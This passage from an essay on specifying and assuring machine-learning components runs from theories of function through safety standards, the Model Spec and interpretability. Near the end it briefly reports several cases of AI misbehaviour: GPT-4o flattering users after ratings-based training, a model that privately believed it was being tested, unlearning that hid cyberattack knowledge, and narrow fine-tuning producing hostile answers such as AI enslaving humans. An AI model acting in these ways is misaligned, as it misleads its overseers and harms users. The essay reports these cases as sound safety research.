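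Artiga combines the two sources. In a paradigm case of artifact function, people have reproduced that type of thing partly because it had a certain effect, and someone in control also designs, produces or intends to use it for that effect. Once the company has copied the detector into its cars, finding people on crosswalks meets both conditions. Finding people elsewhere meets only the second, so it is a more marginal function.

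### The part a thing plays in a system

In the account that goes back to Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), an item's function is what it contributes to the workings of a larger system, regardless of the item's history or anyone's intentions. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* describes the method as explaining a capacity of the system by breaking it down into simpler capacities, organised in a particular way.

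A researcher might find that one group of weights in the detector responds to parallel white bars, another responds to upright figures, and the output rises steeply only when both respond. Each group then has a causal-role function in the detector's capacity to mark people on crosswalks. When the woman crossed away from the stripes, every group behaved as it always does, so nothing malfunctioned on a simple reading of Cummins.

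Artiga gives the usual objections to causal-role accounts of function. One is that almost any effect contributes to some capacity of some system, so these accounts don't clearly separate a laptop fan's cooling from its noise. Another is that if an item has a function only when it makes its contribution, an item that fails to make it has no function and so cannot malfunction. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* calls this second argument deeply flawed and develops a causal-role account that allows for dysfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies argued that selection accounts cannot allow for malfunction either, but Sullivan-Bissett (2016) disputes this in *Malfunction defended*.

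Accident investigators need the causal-role notion of function whether or not they call the miss a malfunction, because it explains how the miss happened and suggests which images to add to the training set. But a complete account of what the detector does would not show that it ought to do something else. Millikan considers Cummins's functions different from her own but equally legitimate, and complains that other philosophers keep treating the two as rivals.

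### A justified plan for using it

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed the ICE theory for technology, and they describe it in *The ICE-function theory* (2010). The letters stand for intention, causal role and evolution, and they say they took elements from all three kinds of account. Their basic notion is the use plan, a series of actions, including the handling of objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot, fills the filter with ground coffee and so on. In the detector's use plan, the driver drives with the system switched on, the camera supplies images, and the brake responds to the network's output. The goal is to avoid hitting anyone.

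In the short statement of the theory by Houkes and Vermaas, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan, if three conditions hold:

- **I:** the person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of it.
- **C:** the person can justify these beliefs.
- **E:** the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds the beliefs.

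Whether the crosswalk detector can be said to malfunction depends on who ascribes its function. Its developers know, or could easily find out, that nearly all their images show people on crosswalks. They therefore cannot justify the belief that it finds pedestrians everywhere, and were never entitled to give it that function. A driver who has read in the manual that the car brakes for pedestrians has better grounds, because testimony from a competent maker can justify a belief. The driver can therefore say that the detector malfunctioned. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by noting that proper use, which follows a socially recognised plan, is not always effective.

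An assessor has to judge the detector by what the developers were justified in believing about it, since the driver's trust depends on the developers' trust. If the developers had tested the detector on thousands of people away from crosswalks with good results, their belief would have been justified. A rare miss would then be a malfunction for them as well as for the driver.

A difficulty arises once the developers learn about the misses, because they no longer believe that the detector has the capacity. De Ridder considers a similar case, in which a practical joker has removed the microphone from a phone. The owner knows that the phone can't transmit speech, but still thinks that transmitting speech is its function. De Ridder therefore lets condition I include the belief that an object should have the capacity. The phone should be able to transmit speech because it could if the joker had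 left the microphone alone, and a worn-out light bulb should be able to give light because it once could. Neither reason applies to the detector, because nobody tampered with it and it never reliably found people away from crosswalks. The only remaining reason to say that it should find them is that its makers said it would.

Philosophers sometimes count it against a theory if it denies functions to things that never worked. Artiga wants to say that an eye-shaped amulet is for warding off the evil eye, and that bug zappers are for reducing the number of mosquitoes nearby, although some evidence suggests that they may increase it. People may talk this way, but a safety assessor has good reason to prefer the ICE theory, because under condition C a detector has a safety function only if its makers can support that claim with evidence.

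### Whether test results are enough

The makers of a trained network usually have many test results and little explanation of how its weights produce them. Whether that satisfies condition C depends partly on how strictly the condition is read. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the condition requires knowledge of the causal roles of the object's physical capacities, which would exclude most networks. Houkes and Vermaas's short statement requires only that the person can justify the beliefs on the basis of some account. On De Ridder's reading, an ordinary user's account may be testimony or observation. An engineer's is typically a scientific explanation, though other evidence is also acceptable.

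An example from medicine supports the more lenient reading. Doctors had given aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins. It would be odd to say that aspirin became a painkiller only then, because its effect on a great many patients had already justified the belief that it relieved pain.

Test results can therefore justify attributing a function to a network, but only one no broader than the tests. If the detector finds 9,900 of 10,000 people on crosswalks, its makers have good evidence that it can find people on crosswalks but hardly any that it can find them elsewhere.

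Condition I also requires the makers to believe that the car avoids people partly because the network can detect pedestrians. This belief about why the plan succeeds is harder to justify from a score. In the example, the car avoids people because the network can detect figures on stripes, and when every test image shows a crosswalk, a network with either capacity gets the same score. The makers could tell the two capacities apart without understanding any of the network's weights, by editing the stripes out of some images and checking whether the output falls from 0.99 to 0.2. But someone first has to suspect that the stripes matter. The designers of the thrust-reverser interlock knew which conditions to vary because they had chosen what it would respond to.

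### Components and whole artifacts

Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, argues that a full description of a device uses five concepts: structure, behaviour, function, action and goal. Engineers often talk as if a device's function followed from its physical structure alone, which leaves the actions and goals unstated.

Vermaas also found that the ICE theory fits this way of talking for components but not for whole artifacts. An engineer who has the interlock's wiring diagram can work out what each switch does without asking why anyone wants the reversers locked in flight. To say what the whole interlock is for, the engineer has to know about pilots, landings and the danger of reverse thrust in the air. The ICE theory allows both kinds of description. *Engineering, science and biology* distinguishes functions relative to a use plan from functional roles that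 engineers ascribe by physical and chemical analysis, without reference to a plan.

Engineers have to treat a detector like a whole artifact, even though it is a component of a car and one would expect them to find its function from its structure. They know what it is for because they know what drivers want and how the brake uses its output, and the weights add almost nothing to this. Inside the network, where engineers would normally use structure alone, they mostly cannot say what the parts do. Interpretability research may identify some of these roles, as with the imagined groups of weights for stripes and figures. But a researcher who finds a group that responds to stripes has learned something it does, and would still need the use plan to decide whether the detector ought to contain it.

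### What a language model is for

People disagree even about the function of a general-purpose language model as a whole. A common view is that it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), because developers first trained it to do that. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls this "an engineering fact". They reply that this kind of reduction has no natural stopping point, since one could equally say that the model only multiplies numbers. People instead say that it predicts words because training adjusted the numbers to make it do so, and by the same reasoning later training can give it further functions.

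Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer began selling it as one and adapted it, for example by adding colours. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its basic formula has stayed largely the same, so in their view it is still just a water displacer. They liken language models to Play-Doh, because developers train the models further to answer questions, give advice and write in an agreeable tone.

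This is a good argument against the claim that models only predict tokens, but it doesn't show that a model's function is to give correct advice. If further training relies on people's ratings, it favours answers that people rate highly, which are not always true. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As with the crosswalk detector, the model did what training had rewarded, and its makers still considered it faulty.

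A training objective also leaves open which abilities a model acquires. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model can predict the words of a physics textbook better if it has some internal grasp of physics, so training for prediction may select for the ability to track the world. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that the training task cannot settle which abilities a model acquires, because the word representations produced by training work well in many other tasks that depend on meaning.

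Williams (2025) argues more cautiously, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, that patterns inside a model may match the world by coincidence, or because they match something else, such as patterns in text, that better explains the model's success. To show that a model represents the world, researchers must show that it uses the match in a way that explains how it performs a task. The makers of the crosswalk detector have the same problem when they try to tell whether it uses the person or the stripes.

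Safety engineers can avoid much of this debate by asking about one use at a time. Houkes and Vermaas note that phones and electronic organisers with ever more features belong to many definite use plans, or clearly to none. A language model is an extreme case. If a hospital writes down how its doctors should use a model to summarise patient records, tests it on such records and trains the staff, the model can have the function of summarising records there. A summary that leaves out an allergy is then a malfunction. If a doctor there asks the same model on a whim to work out a child's dose, and neither the hospital nor the developer has tested or recommended that use, a wrong dose may do just as much harm, but under the ICE theory it is not a malfunction, because nobody had justifiably given the model that function.

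## From requirements to internal structure

Once people have agreed what a component is for, safety engineers write that down as a requirement, then break it into smaller requirements until each is simple enough to build and test. A pedestrian detector also has a top-level requirement, but its makers cannot break that requirement down in the same way.

### One requirement, down to a line of code

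A thrust-reverser interlock must keep the reversers locked unless the aircraft is on the ground. A programmer cannot code "on the ground" directly, because no single sensor reports it. The University of York's *The importance of intent*, by Rob Ashmore, a fellow of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes what engineers have to do instead. They start by treating the aircraft as on the ground when both landing-gear switches are closed. But a switch might be damaged, and the requirement is meant to cover that case too, so they also accept weight on one leg if the wheel on that leg is turning faster than a set speed. This second rule also covers a crosswind landing on one leg, but it fails if the runway is so wet that the wheel slides instead of turning.

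In a program, the result fits on one line:

`on_ground = (left and right) or (left and left_wheel_fast) or (right and right_wheel_fast)`

Someone has written down a reason for each of the three brackets. Each of the four inputs is either true or false, so a tester can try all 16 combinations. The answer should be true in eight of them. If the programmer typed `left_wheel_fast` in the last bracket by mistake, the program would give the wrong answer when only the right leg carries weight and only the right wheel is turning, and the tester could look up which requirement the code had broken.

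Traceability also helps reviewers find mistakes in the requirements. For example, the wheels are still spinning just after take-off, so if the left switch has stuck closed, the second bracket is true and the reversers unlock in the air. The original design, with two switches in series, would have prevented this. A reviewer can find the fault by comparing the line of code with the top-level requirement, and the engineers then know which brackets to change.

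### The same attempt for a pedestrian detector

For the car, the requirement "brake before hitting a pedestrian" leads to the requirement "detect pedestrians in the camera image". Engineers can easily trace the second requirement back to the hazard, but to break it down further they need a definition of a pedestrian that a programmer could use. "An upright figure with two legs" leaves out wheelchair users and a child crouching over a ball. Adding a rule for wheelchairs doesn't help with a man whose lower half is behind a parked car, and a looser rule about heads and shoulders also matches shop-window dummies.

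More effort may not solve this. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take up an earlier suggestion that tasks of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories, and that people also rely on examples. If so, a component that recognises pedestrians may also have to learn from examples.

Engineers therefore specify the task by example, through the marked images in the training set. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set can't replace a specification, because a specification also covers cases that nobody has listed. The interlock's line of code gives an answer for every landing, while a million marked images give the right answer only for those images, and dangerous situations are often rare. Training also doesn't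 verify the network, since it fits the network to the same images that are supposed to define success.

So the chain first breaks because nobody has a complete statement of the correct output. If the engineers still wrote some sub-requirements, such as finding wheelchair users, people half hidden by cars and people in dark clothes, it would break again because they cannot identify which of the detector's weights implement each one. Largely the same millions of weights help with all three, whereas each sub-requirement for the interlock would have its own bracket.

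The engineers notice this as soon as they have to change something. If the detector misses too many wheelchair users, they can add more images of them and retrain it, but this may change nearly every weight, including the ones that helped to find people in dark clothes. Two training runs can also produce networks that pass the same tests but behave differently in other situations. Salay and colleagues discuss the extreme case of an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands. They argue that even if someone identifies distinct functional units inside it, those units emerged in training, and a slightly different training set can change them arbitrarily. They recommend that the car standard not encourage end-to-end networks and warn that a single large component can have the same problem.

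Engineers can still write requirements for the data, such as a certain number of images with wheelchair users or with pedestrians away from crosswalks, and check the collection against them. Ashmore suggests listing the cases to cover by thinking about the intent of the original requirement, as the interlock's makers did with crosswinds and damaged switches. The engineers then ask how the training data represent each case and how their checks address it. Some cases are hard or unethical to collect, such as a real child running in front of a car. Even a complete list would show only that the images are suitable, without linking any of them to a part of the network.

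### What carried over from the car standard

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Part 6 recommends software development techniques depending on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed the 2011 first edition to see which techniques would still work if a developer trained a component instead of programming it.

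They counted 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units, and sorted those 34 into three groups. Some carry over to networks unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. For example, a tester can try extreme inputs on a network as easily as on a program. Fault injection also carries over, since an engineer can break connections in a network on purpose to see what happens. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together. About 40% do not apply at all, such as the rule against using the same variable name for two things, which has no meaning for a network.

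That last example makes the 40% look less alarming, because a network does not need a rule about variable names. The rule exists to keep code clear so people can find mistakes in it, and Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should require that result instead of the particular technique. This is sensible for variable names, but nobody had a technique that would make a network as clear as well-written code. The new wording would therefore have set a requirement that nobody knew how to meet for networks.

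The follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki is more useful because it separates the effect of having no specification from the effect of having a finished component that nobody can interpret. They started with a list of 83 methods in the standard and selected those for verification, which compare each stage of the design with the one before, and those for testing. They then calculated what share would still be usable in each case, counting a highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one and averaging the results over the four ASILs.

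| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor an interpretable structure, so it can keep at most the lower figure in each column, 26% of the recommended verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. These percentages count methods, and nobody knows how much safety each method contributes. They also describe an old edition of one standard, and committees have since written separate life-cycle standards for machine learning. Still, they help explain why developers of networks rely so heavily on testing. When a component has a specification but nobody can interpret its internal structure, almost all the testing methods still apply,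 but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

### The railway amendment

In April 2026, CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment on machine learning to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft describes the same two breaks, and iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a standards seller's listing, reproduces its explanation. Under the standard, developers break requirements down and verify each step, much as they do under IEC 61508. In machine learning, according to the draft, they do not break requirements down in a way that can be traced to parts of the software. The training data are also likely to represent the possible inputs incompletely, so developers cannot easily show how much their tests cover.

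The committee does not treat the whole of machine learning as a special case. Developers build the untrained model and the training algorithm by conventional software engineering, and the draft would hold both to the standard's ordinary requirements if the function has a safety integrity level. The difficulty lies in what comes out of training. The draft lists four challenges as hard, in the sense that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or with any now under development:

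1. **Training data.** The data must be accurate and include enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that the network will meet a situation they do not represent.
2. **Verification.** Because nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, developers do not know what their tests cover and cannot make up for it by other means, such as static analysis (checking a program without running it).
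3. **Validation.** People use machine learning because it generalises to cases that nobody defined beforehand, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
4. **Adversarial attacks and missing causality.** An attacker may fool a network with a small change to its input, and a network may rely on things that merely accompany what it should detect, as the crosswalk detector relied on stripes.

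The first and third challenges come from the missing specification, and the second comes from the unreadable structure. The committee overstates the second, since researchers can now analyse quite a lot of what happens inside a network. But no one can yet analyse a network as thoroughly as a static analysis tool analyses a program.

The amendment would do little about this. The committee made only broadly editorial changes and added no technical requirements, reasoning that standards for machine learning in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. Much of the new text concerns AI tools that help people write and test conventional software. The amendment is also still a draft. CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and iTeh lists it as unpublished, with publication planned for 25 April 2027. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) page for its national version, *Railway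 Applications*, shows that voting closed on 5 June and lists no later stage.

### Constraints in place of a complete specification

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by not trying to define the correct output for every image. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. He proposes constraints on the network's behaviour that allow for a limited amount of error. They take the form of a contract, which he developed in earlier work with colleagues. If an input i meets the assumptions A, the output of the system M must meet the guarantees G:

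for every i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a poor requirement. It needs to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the pedestrian may be, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

The last of these can be worked out from the brakes. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and someone steps into view 25 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, and a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes bite takes another 4. This leaves 7 metres, which the car covers in half a second. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces ten in that time. The engineers keep half of them as a margin, so the detector may miss the person in five images running but not in six. The requirement could then read:

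- **Assumptions:** the car is travelling at 50 km/h or less in daylight on a dry road, and a person at least 1 metre tall comes into view at least 25 metres ahead, no more than half hidden.
- **Guarantee:** the detector never misses that person in more than five consecutive images while the car is approaching.
- **Acceptance criterion:** the guarantee holds in at least 99.9% of such encounters.

A real requirement would also limit false alarms, because braking hard without need can cause a crash. The 99.9% figure is only an illustration, and engineers would have to derive the real one from the risk assessment.

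The limit on consecutive misses matters because an assessor who asked only for the average miss rate could not tell a detector that misses people at random from one that misses the same people every time. If a detector misses people in 5% of images, at random, the chance that it misses one person in six particular images in a row is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million. The crosswalk detector also misses people in about 5% of images if 5% of pedestrians are away from crosswalks, but it misses those same people in every image. It therefore breaks the guarantee in one encounter out of 20 and fails the acceptance criterion by a wide margin.

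Burton lists other guarantees. Engineers can require that small changes in lighting or sensor noise do not change the result, or that the network's confidence be realistic, so that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Sometimes they can write a partial specification of the object itself. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A simple program could use this rule to discard a giant figure on a billboard.

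This is an improvement because it gives the assessor a requirement to check that was written down before the results were seen. It also connects the requirement to the hazard, since the five permitted misses follow from the car's speed and brakes. But the contract still uses the word "person", which in practice means whatever the people who marked the test images took to be a person. If they overlooked someone behind a hedge, or had no rule for a rider pushing a scooter, the contract has the same gap.

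The other weakness is the phrase "for every i". Nobody can check every possible encounter, so Burton replaces the phrase with a probability, which engineers estimate from the share of test cases in which the guarantee fails. That estimate depends on the mix of cases, and Burton acknowledges that no one can perfectly describe the mix a car will meet on real roads. If everyone in the test images were on a crosswalk, the crosswalk detector would pass. The contract also doesn't help anyone trace the requirement further down. It applies to the network and any program that filters its output, but doesn't specify which weights keep the number of consecutive misses below six.

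### Behaviour descriptions for language models

A constraint of this kind can also work for a language model in a narrow job. A hospital that uses one to summarise patient records could require that every allergy in a record appear in the summary, and a clerk or a simple program could check many summaries for this. A developer that sells the same model to everyone cannot write such requirements for every use. Some developers instead publish a description of how they want their models to behave in general.

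OpenAI's Model Spec is one of the most detailed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants without saying how training produces it. That is proper for a specification, and the requirement for the thrust reversers doesn't mention switches either. The Model Spec contains a few hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, a larger number of defaults that they can override, and a ranking that settles conflicts between instructions. For grey areas, it gives considerations to weigh and short examples, which usually show one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to the same request. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the unacceptable answer begins with a lecture on ethics.

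Such a document has some of the value of a specification. OpenAI points out that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The company has also published test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each, linking statements to tests. Without the document, people could keep arguing about whether a model that refuses to write the tobacco plan is working properly.

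OpenAI's Model Spec differs from an engineering specification in how it relates to the product. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. The company acknowledges that its models do not fully match the document, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. When training produces behaviour that contradicts the document, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. Engineers also revise requirements, and sometimes the product is right and the text is wrong. But a safety assessor would want a reason for each change to the document that did not depend on what the model already did.

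On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the revision also dropped most of the style rules.

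The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The new text, as quoted there, says that a model which only follows instructions literally fails where it is most needed, "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". It warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model may raise this, but it should not treat its guess about the user's later feelings as a decision the user has already made.

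This advice is reasonable, but an assessor would have trouble testing a model against it, because two careful people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model should have mentioned the possible regret. The interlock's specification, by contrast, determines the answer for all 16 combinations, including those nobody considered separately. Examples could narrow the disagreement, but Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added ones have answers that several considerations already favour, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's training examples would leave out the hard cases if they showed only people in plain view.

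The change is smaller than the new structure suggests. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and it keeps the fixed limits and the ranking of instructions. OpenAI had argued in March that a written framework becomes more important as models improve, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. An assessor can therefore still use the firm rules as requirements. For the rest, the Spec describes how a model should decide, and the assessor has to examine many conversations to find out whether the model decides well.

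### Whether interpretability can restore the trace

If researchers could read a network's structure, they might repair the second break in the chain even though no one designed it. Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar aim. It wanted to break a network down into understandable components and describe how they work together to produce its behaviour, which is very nearly the technological explanation De Ridder describes.

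The team has now made that a lower priority. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that it would focus on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

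Trained networks are at least partly readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had been too pessimistic about this. The essay is about neurons, the small units in a network that each combine many inputs into one number. Researchers had found individual neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, most famously one in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks put unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that instead.

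Cammarata went back to the original neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that gradually acquire related functions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

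His result for image networks bears more directly on the pedestrian detector. Cammarata rebuilt InceptionV1, an early image network, with other researchers' improvements for helping deep networks learn. He kept its size and training data the same. In the last layer of the new version, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If this holds for detectors, engineers could make their networks much more readable just by choosing a better architecture. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job for a neuron.

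But labeling every neuron would not by itself provide a trace. The interlock's wiring diagram shows what each switch responds to and that nothing else can open the valve. A reviewer who had found the crosswalk detector's neurons for stripes and for upright figures would still need to know how they combine, and whether other neurons can raise or lower the output in rain or at night. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, share Cammarata's view that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. They also report that language models store facts in a distributed way, so even one fact has no single location in the network.

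Other researchers translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. If the recovered numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information in them. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by independent methods. Lindsey regards such tools as promising but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

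These methods help an assessor investigate a particular suspicion, which can be valuable even without a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki argued in 2018 that anyone who could read a pedestrian detector would recognise bad logic in it, because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. An engineer who saw that the output depended on stripes would know something was wrong without a written requirement. It would not matter much that nobody had chosen the structure, as long as the reading was accurate and covered everything that could affect the output. But the engineer would have to read the network again after each round of training.

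Shone and Dunlap give an example of what such a reading can add to a test. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then test whether its answers on the subject have become less accurate. Shone and Dunlap examined models from which developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped show how.

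## Behaviour that no requirement asked for

A model that retains knowledge its developers tried to remove can do more than they want it to. Safety engineers have always had to look for extra capabilities of this kind, which the Overarching Properties cover under innocuity. Aviation engineers search software for them in an unusually systematic way.

### Structural coverage

DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance for software. Under it, verification has to show that a system behaves as specified and has no unintended behaviour, as Goodloe explains in the NASA presentation *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*. To look for unintended behaviour, engineers use structural coverage analysis, in which they write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

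Suppose the program that controls the thrust-reverser lock contains these two lines:

`if on_ground: unlock()`

`if left_wheel_speed == 999: unlock()`

A programmer added the second line so that colleagues could open the valve on a workbench, and forgot to delete it. The testers try all 16 combinations of the four true-or-false inputs at ordinary wheel speeds, and the program passes every time. But a faulty sensor might send 999 as an error code, which would unlock the reversers in flight.

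The coverage report shows that the second `unlock()` never ran, so the engineers have to account for it. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement. If the code has no purpose, they remove it. If it belongs to another version of the aircraft, they have to show that it cannot run in this one.

The programmer could have hidden the extra behaviour better by writing `if on_ground or left_wheel_speed == 999: unlock()`. The tests now run the whole line, and its condition is true in some tests and false in others. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C therefore requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself. No test based on the requirements sets the wheel speed to 999, so the coverage report shows that the second part never changes the result.

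AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) reports on a machine learning project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US aviation regulator. It explains that engineers can claim software does only what they intended because they combine tests drawn from requirements with a structure that people can read. Programmers divide a program into pieces with separate jobs, so a piece that no test runs is good evidence of a job nobody asked for. Checking which code the tests run doesn't find every fault, though. If someone typed the wrong speed threshold, the tests would run that line but might still miss the mistake.

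### Neuron coverage

Ordinary code coverage is almost no help in judging how thoroughly a pedestrian detector has been tested. The program that runs the trained network does the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road may run all of its code. AVSI compares relying on this measure to judging an operating system by how much of the hypervisor (the program underneath it) the tests have run.

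Researchers have therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that become active for at least one test image. Suppose the crosswalk detector has some neurons that respond to upright figures and others that respond to stripes. One image of a person on a crosswalk activates them all, so the tester can report full coverage. The detector still misses a woman who crosses away from the stripes, because her image produces a new combination of activity in neurons the test already covered. Counting weights doesn't help either, because both calculations use the same weights.

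AVSI mentions a small network for aircraft collision avoidance that has 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs. If each neuron is either on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but no set of tests could cover a useful share of the rest.

A neuron that stays inactive during testing is also hard to interpret. It might respond to wheelchair users, who were absent from the test images, or it might do nothing useful. AVSI reasonably recommends investigating such neurons, but engineers cannot trace them to a requirement.

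For some networks, it is unclear which behaviour counts as unrequested. Goodloe separates tasks that engineers could also program conventionally from tasks specified only by a large set of data. For the first kind, engineers can still write down what the network must not do. For the second, someone could argue that sensitivity to stripes was part of the specification, since training on the images rewarded it.

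### Equal scores, different networks

Another company that trained a detector on the same images would probably also get one that relies on stripes, because that reliance comes from the images. Other unrequested behaviour depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. These networks may behave differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure determines which of them it produces.

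In one case, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. They then compared the copies on ordinary test images, strongly distorted images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

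| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

Every copy did badly on pixelated images, but some did much worse than others. The spread in scores was more than 20 times as large as on ordinary images, though on ObjectNet it was only about twice as large. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones.

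The same thing happened with networks meant for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random start of the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Designers of conventional systems also have to make decisions that the requirements leave open. Under DO-178C, they record each such decision as a derived requirement and pass it to the people who assess safety. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, how well a network coped with pixelated images depended on the random seed used in training, so nobody had made a decision that could be recorded. An engineer who wants a particular behaviour has to test for it explicitly, as they recommend.

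These networks are old now. More recently, researchers have studied the related question of whether a language model could learn a narrow task equally well without developing bad behaviour outside that task.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a language model, which means training the finished model a little further on examples of one task. They expect this to change how it does that task and not much else. Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for their paper in *Nature*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks with insecure answers. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such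 as suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

The insecure code alone does not explain this effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that it did not appear when models were trained on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code requested for a harmless educational reason. The models seem to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

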